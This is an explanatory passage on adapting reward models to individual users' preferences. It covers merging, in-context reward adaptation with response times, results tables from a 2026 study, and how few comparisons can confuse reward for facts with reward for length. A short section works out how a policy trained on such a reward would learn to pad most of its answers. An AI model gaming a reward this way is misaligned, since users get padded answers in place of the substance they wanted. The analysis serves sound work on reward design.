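Sometimes a reward model fails on a new task because it lacks knowledge of the subject. *DogeRM* (2024) merges a general reward model with a language model fine-tuned on mathematics or code. In the simplest kind of merging, the developer takes a weighted average of the two models' parameters, which requires no further training and no comparisons from the new domain.

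Merging can help a reward model recognise a correct proof, but the model still has to learn whether the user wants a short proof or a long one. A developer could merge first and then fit a few weights to that preference.

### Placing the comparisons in the input

Language models can often pick up a task from examples in their input, an ability called in-context learning. A reward model could likewise pick up a preference from comparisons in its input. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, May 2026) studies how well this works for judges unlike those in the training data.

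Their model receives a list of comparisons, each consisting of the two options' features and the judge's choice, and has to predict the judge's choice on a new pair. As in the factored models, they assume the judge's reward is a weighted sum of known features.

In the synthetic experiment, the weights of the training judges came from two clusters and those of the unseen judges from a third. The two models trained were a very simple network with one "linear attention" layer and GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. The table includes results with response times, the proposed extra signal.

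| Information about each example | Judges | Simple network | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice only | Familiar type | 93.6% | 92.5% |
| Choice only | Unseen type | 78.3% | 69.4% |
| Choice and response time | Familiar type | 87.8% | 90.5% |
| Choice and response time | Unseen type | 89.1% | 87.5% |

Accuracy fell by 15 points for the simple network and 23 points for GPT-2 on unseen types of judges when the models used only the judges' choices. Adding response times recovered most of the loss but slightly lowered accuracy on familiar judges.

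### Why choices alone fell short

Sun and colleagues explain the fall with a theorem about the simple network. The network multiplies each example's feature difference by the choice, coded as +1 or −1, averages the results, and applies a fixed linear rule to the average to estimate the judge's weights. But as the reward gap grows, the average choice rises quickly at first and then levels off near 1, so it is not proportional to the gap.

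The table illustrates this with one feature. The linear rule is set to be right for a gap of 2.

| True reward gap | Better option chosen | Average choice | Gap from the linear rule | Average response time | Gap from choice and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.46 | 1.2 | 0.231 | 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.76 | 2.0 | 0.190 | 2 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.96 | 2.5 | 0.121 | 4 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.999 | 2.6 | 0.062 | 8 |

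The linear rule still picks the right option when there is only one feature, but it can change the ranking when there are several. Suppose a judge gives a weight of 8 to a working remedy and 2 to brevity, and the examples differ on one feature at a time. The rule would treat the remedy as only 1.3 times as important as brevity, instead of four times, and would rank an answer with no working remedy above one that has it if the first were two points briefer.

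The response times come from a standard psychological model in which evidence for the two options builds up, with random noise, until it reaches a threshold. A large reward gap makes the evidence build faster, so people decide obvious cases quickly. In this model,

reward gap = ½ × average choice / average response time.

When the gap doubles from 4 to 8, the share of correct choices barely changes, but the average time halves. The ratio of that share to the average time is therefore proportional to the gap, so a linear rule can recover the weights.

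Sun and colleagues' theorem supports the claim that a network with a fixed linear rule cannot adapt to unseen judges from choices alone. They conclude more broadly that such adaptation is "fundamentally impossible", even with unlimited data. But in the table, each average choice corresponds to exactly one gap, so a rule that allowed for the curve could recover the gap from choices alone. Logistic regression does this when it fits the weights of a factored model.

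A few choices provide little information about how strong a strong preference is. With a gap of 4, the judge picks the worse option about once in 56 comparisons, and with a gap of 8, about once in 3,000. Sixteen examples will rarely distinguish the two gaps, but response times might.

The theorem also doesn't explain the results for GPT-2, which isn't limited to a linear rule but lost more accuracy than the simple network. GPT-2 may instead have learned to recognise the two training clusters and treated each new judge as belonging to one of them. Adding response times also changed the models' prediction target from a choice to a ratio that reflects the strength of preference, which may account for part of the improvement.

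### A test with food choices

For human data, Sun and colleagues used an existing experiment in which 42 people made between 60 and 200 choices each. Every option contained two foods, and the participant would receive one at random. Participants had already rated each food from −10 to 10. The model received five features per option: the two ratings, their squares and their product. The researchers set aside a small group of participants as the unseen type and trained GPT-2 on the others.

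| Information about each example | Judges | 4 examples | 8 examples | 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice only | Familiar | 60.6% | 67.9% | 67.5% |
| Choice only | Unseen | 58.1% | 62.5% | 63.1% |
| Choice and response time | Familiar | 63.3% | 68.1% | 71.0% |
| Choice and response time | Unseen | 60.5% | 66.7% | 70.5% |

Response times raised accuracy on unseen participants by 7.4 points with 16 examples, almost closing the gap with familiar participants, but by only 2.4 points with four. Accuracy fell much less from familiar to unseen participants than in the synthetic experiment, by at most 5.4 points with choices alone, perhaps because people's attitudes to risky snacks differ less than the artificial clusters did.

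These results are weak evidence about training chatbots. The experiments involve no text and no policy, and the features include each person's own ratings of the foods, so the model starts with much of the information it needs. A reward model for the battery question has to infer from the text which properties matter.

Response times would also be harder to interpret, because choosing between two snacks takes a glance, while comparing two long answers takes minutes of reading. Unless the developer subtracted reading time, every preference between long answers would look weak, which would add a new length bias. The formula uses averages over several people with the same criterion, whereas a chatbot user normally judges each pair once. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times may be hard to collect reliably.

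Cai and colleagues provide a closer test with text. The methods they compared include GPO, which feeds a user's earlier comparisons into a network much as Sun and colleagues do, and SynthesizeMe, which has a language model turn those comparisons into a description of the user. For new PRISM users, GPO was right 64.2% of the time, the same as the common reward model. SynthesizeMe was right 63.4% of the time without fine-tuning and 64.5% with it.

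### Five examples that all favour the longer answer

Suppose the developer of the research assistant supplies five comparisons. In each, the preferred answer has one more fact and is 50 words longer than the other. The developer wants to reward facts, but a reward for length fits these choices equally well, as in the earlier example of facts and padding.

A large dataset can have the same fault but usually contains some exceptions. If the longer answer wins 70% of the task's comparisons, five random examples will all favour it 17% of the time, while fifty will almost never all favour it.

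Length is also one of many features that might match the choices by chance. Suppose a reward model has 20 features that don't matter for the task, each equally likely to favour either answer in a pair. The chance that at least one of them perfectly matches five comparisons, by always favouring the winner or always the loser, is 72%. With two such features it is 12%, which is a good reason to keep the number of shared features small. With thirty comparisons, even 20 features would almost never produce a perfect match.

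The fitting method then determines how much credit each feature gets. Five wins out of five would push the weights towards infinity, so developers have to limit them. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), which introduced the PReF method, adds a penalty on the squares of the weights. If the penalty limits the total to 2 points for one fact plus 50 words, the split with the smallest penalty is 1 point each, because 1² + 1² is less than 2² + 0². The resulting reward predicts that an answer with 50 words of padding will beat the same answer without it 73% of the time.

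A prior based on earlier users can divide the credit more sensibly. Suppose their weights for facts averaged 1 with a variance of 1, and their weights for length averaged 0 with a variance of 0.1. The most probable weights that add up to the same total of 2 are then 1.91 for the fact and 0.09 for the length. The padded answer's predicted win rate falls to 52%. With β at 0.05, this small bias would still lead a policy that began by padding half its answers to pad 86% of them.

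The same prior that makes common preferences easier to learn would make it harder to learn an unusual one, such as the dislike of long answers among the customer-service chatbot's users. If two answers differ only by 50 words, one comparison provides at most 0.25 units of information about the weight on length, while a prior variance of 0.1 is equivalent to 10 units. The chatbot's developer would therefore need at least 40 such comparisons to match the information in the prior.

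Estimating uncertainty may not reveal the problem either. In Lee and colleagues' formula for combining examples, five comparisons with equal variance always reduce the variance to a fifth, even if all five repeat the same evidence. Unless the network has learned to give such examples a high variance, the model will become more confident without learning whether the preference was for facts or length.

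Examples that distinguish between possible explanations of a user's choices help more than additional examples that fit them equally well. Suppose the shorter of two answers has one more fact and the other is 50 words longer. A user whose reward is 2 points per fact would prefer the shorter answer 88% of the time, while a user whose reward is 2 points per 50 words would prefer it 12% of the time. Choosing the shorter answer once therefore multiplies the odds that the user is rewarding facts rather than length by 7.4, and choosing it in two such pairs multiplies them by 55. The original five comparisons don't change these odds.

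PReF uses active learning to find such pairs. After each choice, it refits the weights and asks the user about a pair whose outcome is still uncertain. The developer's five comparisons don't settle how much weight to give facts and how much to give length, so the method should favour pairs that separate the two. If the available answers include no such pair, the developer can have a language model pad one answer and shorten another.

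This works only if the shared features distinguish facts from padding. If the original raters' comparisons never separated the two, the network may have learned a single feature that rises with both. No choice of weights can then reward one without the other, however good the five examples are. The developer would have to retrain the features on pairs that do separate them, although every later task could use the new features.
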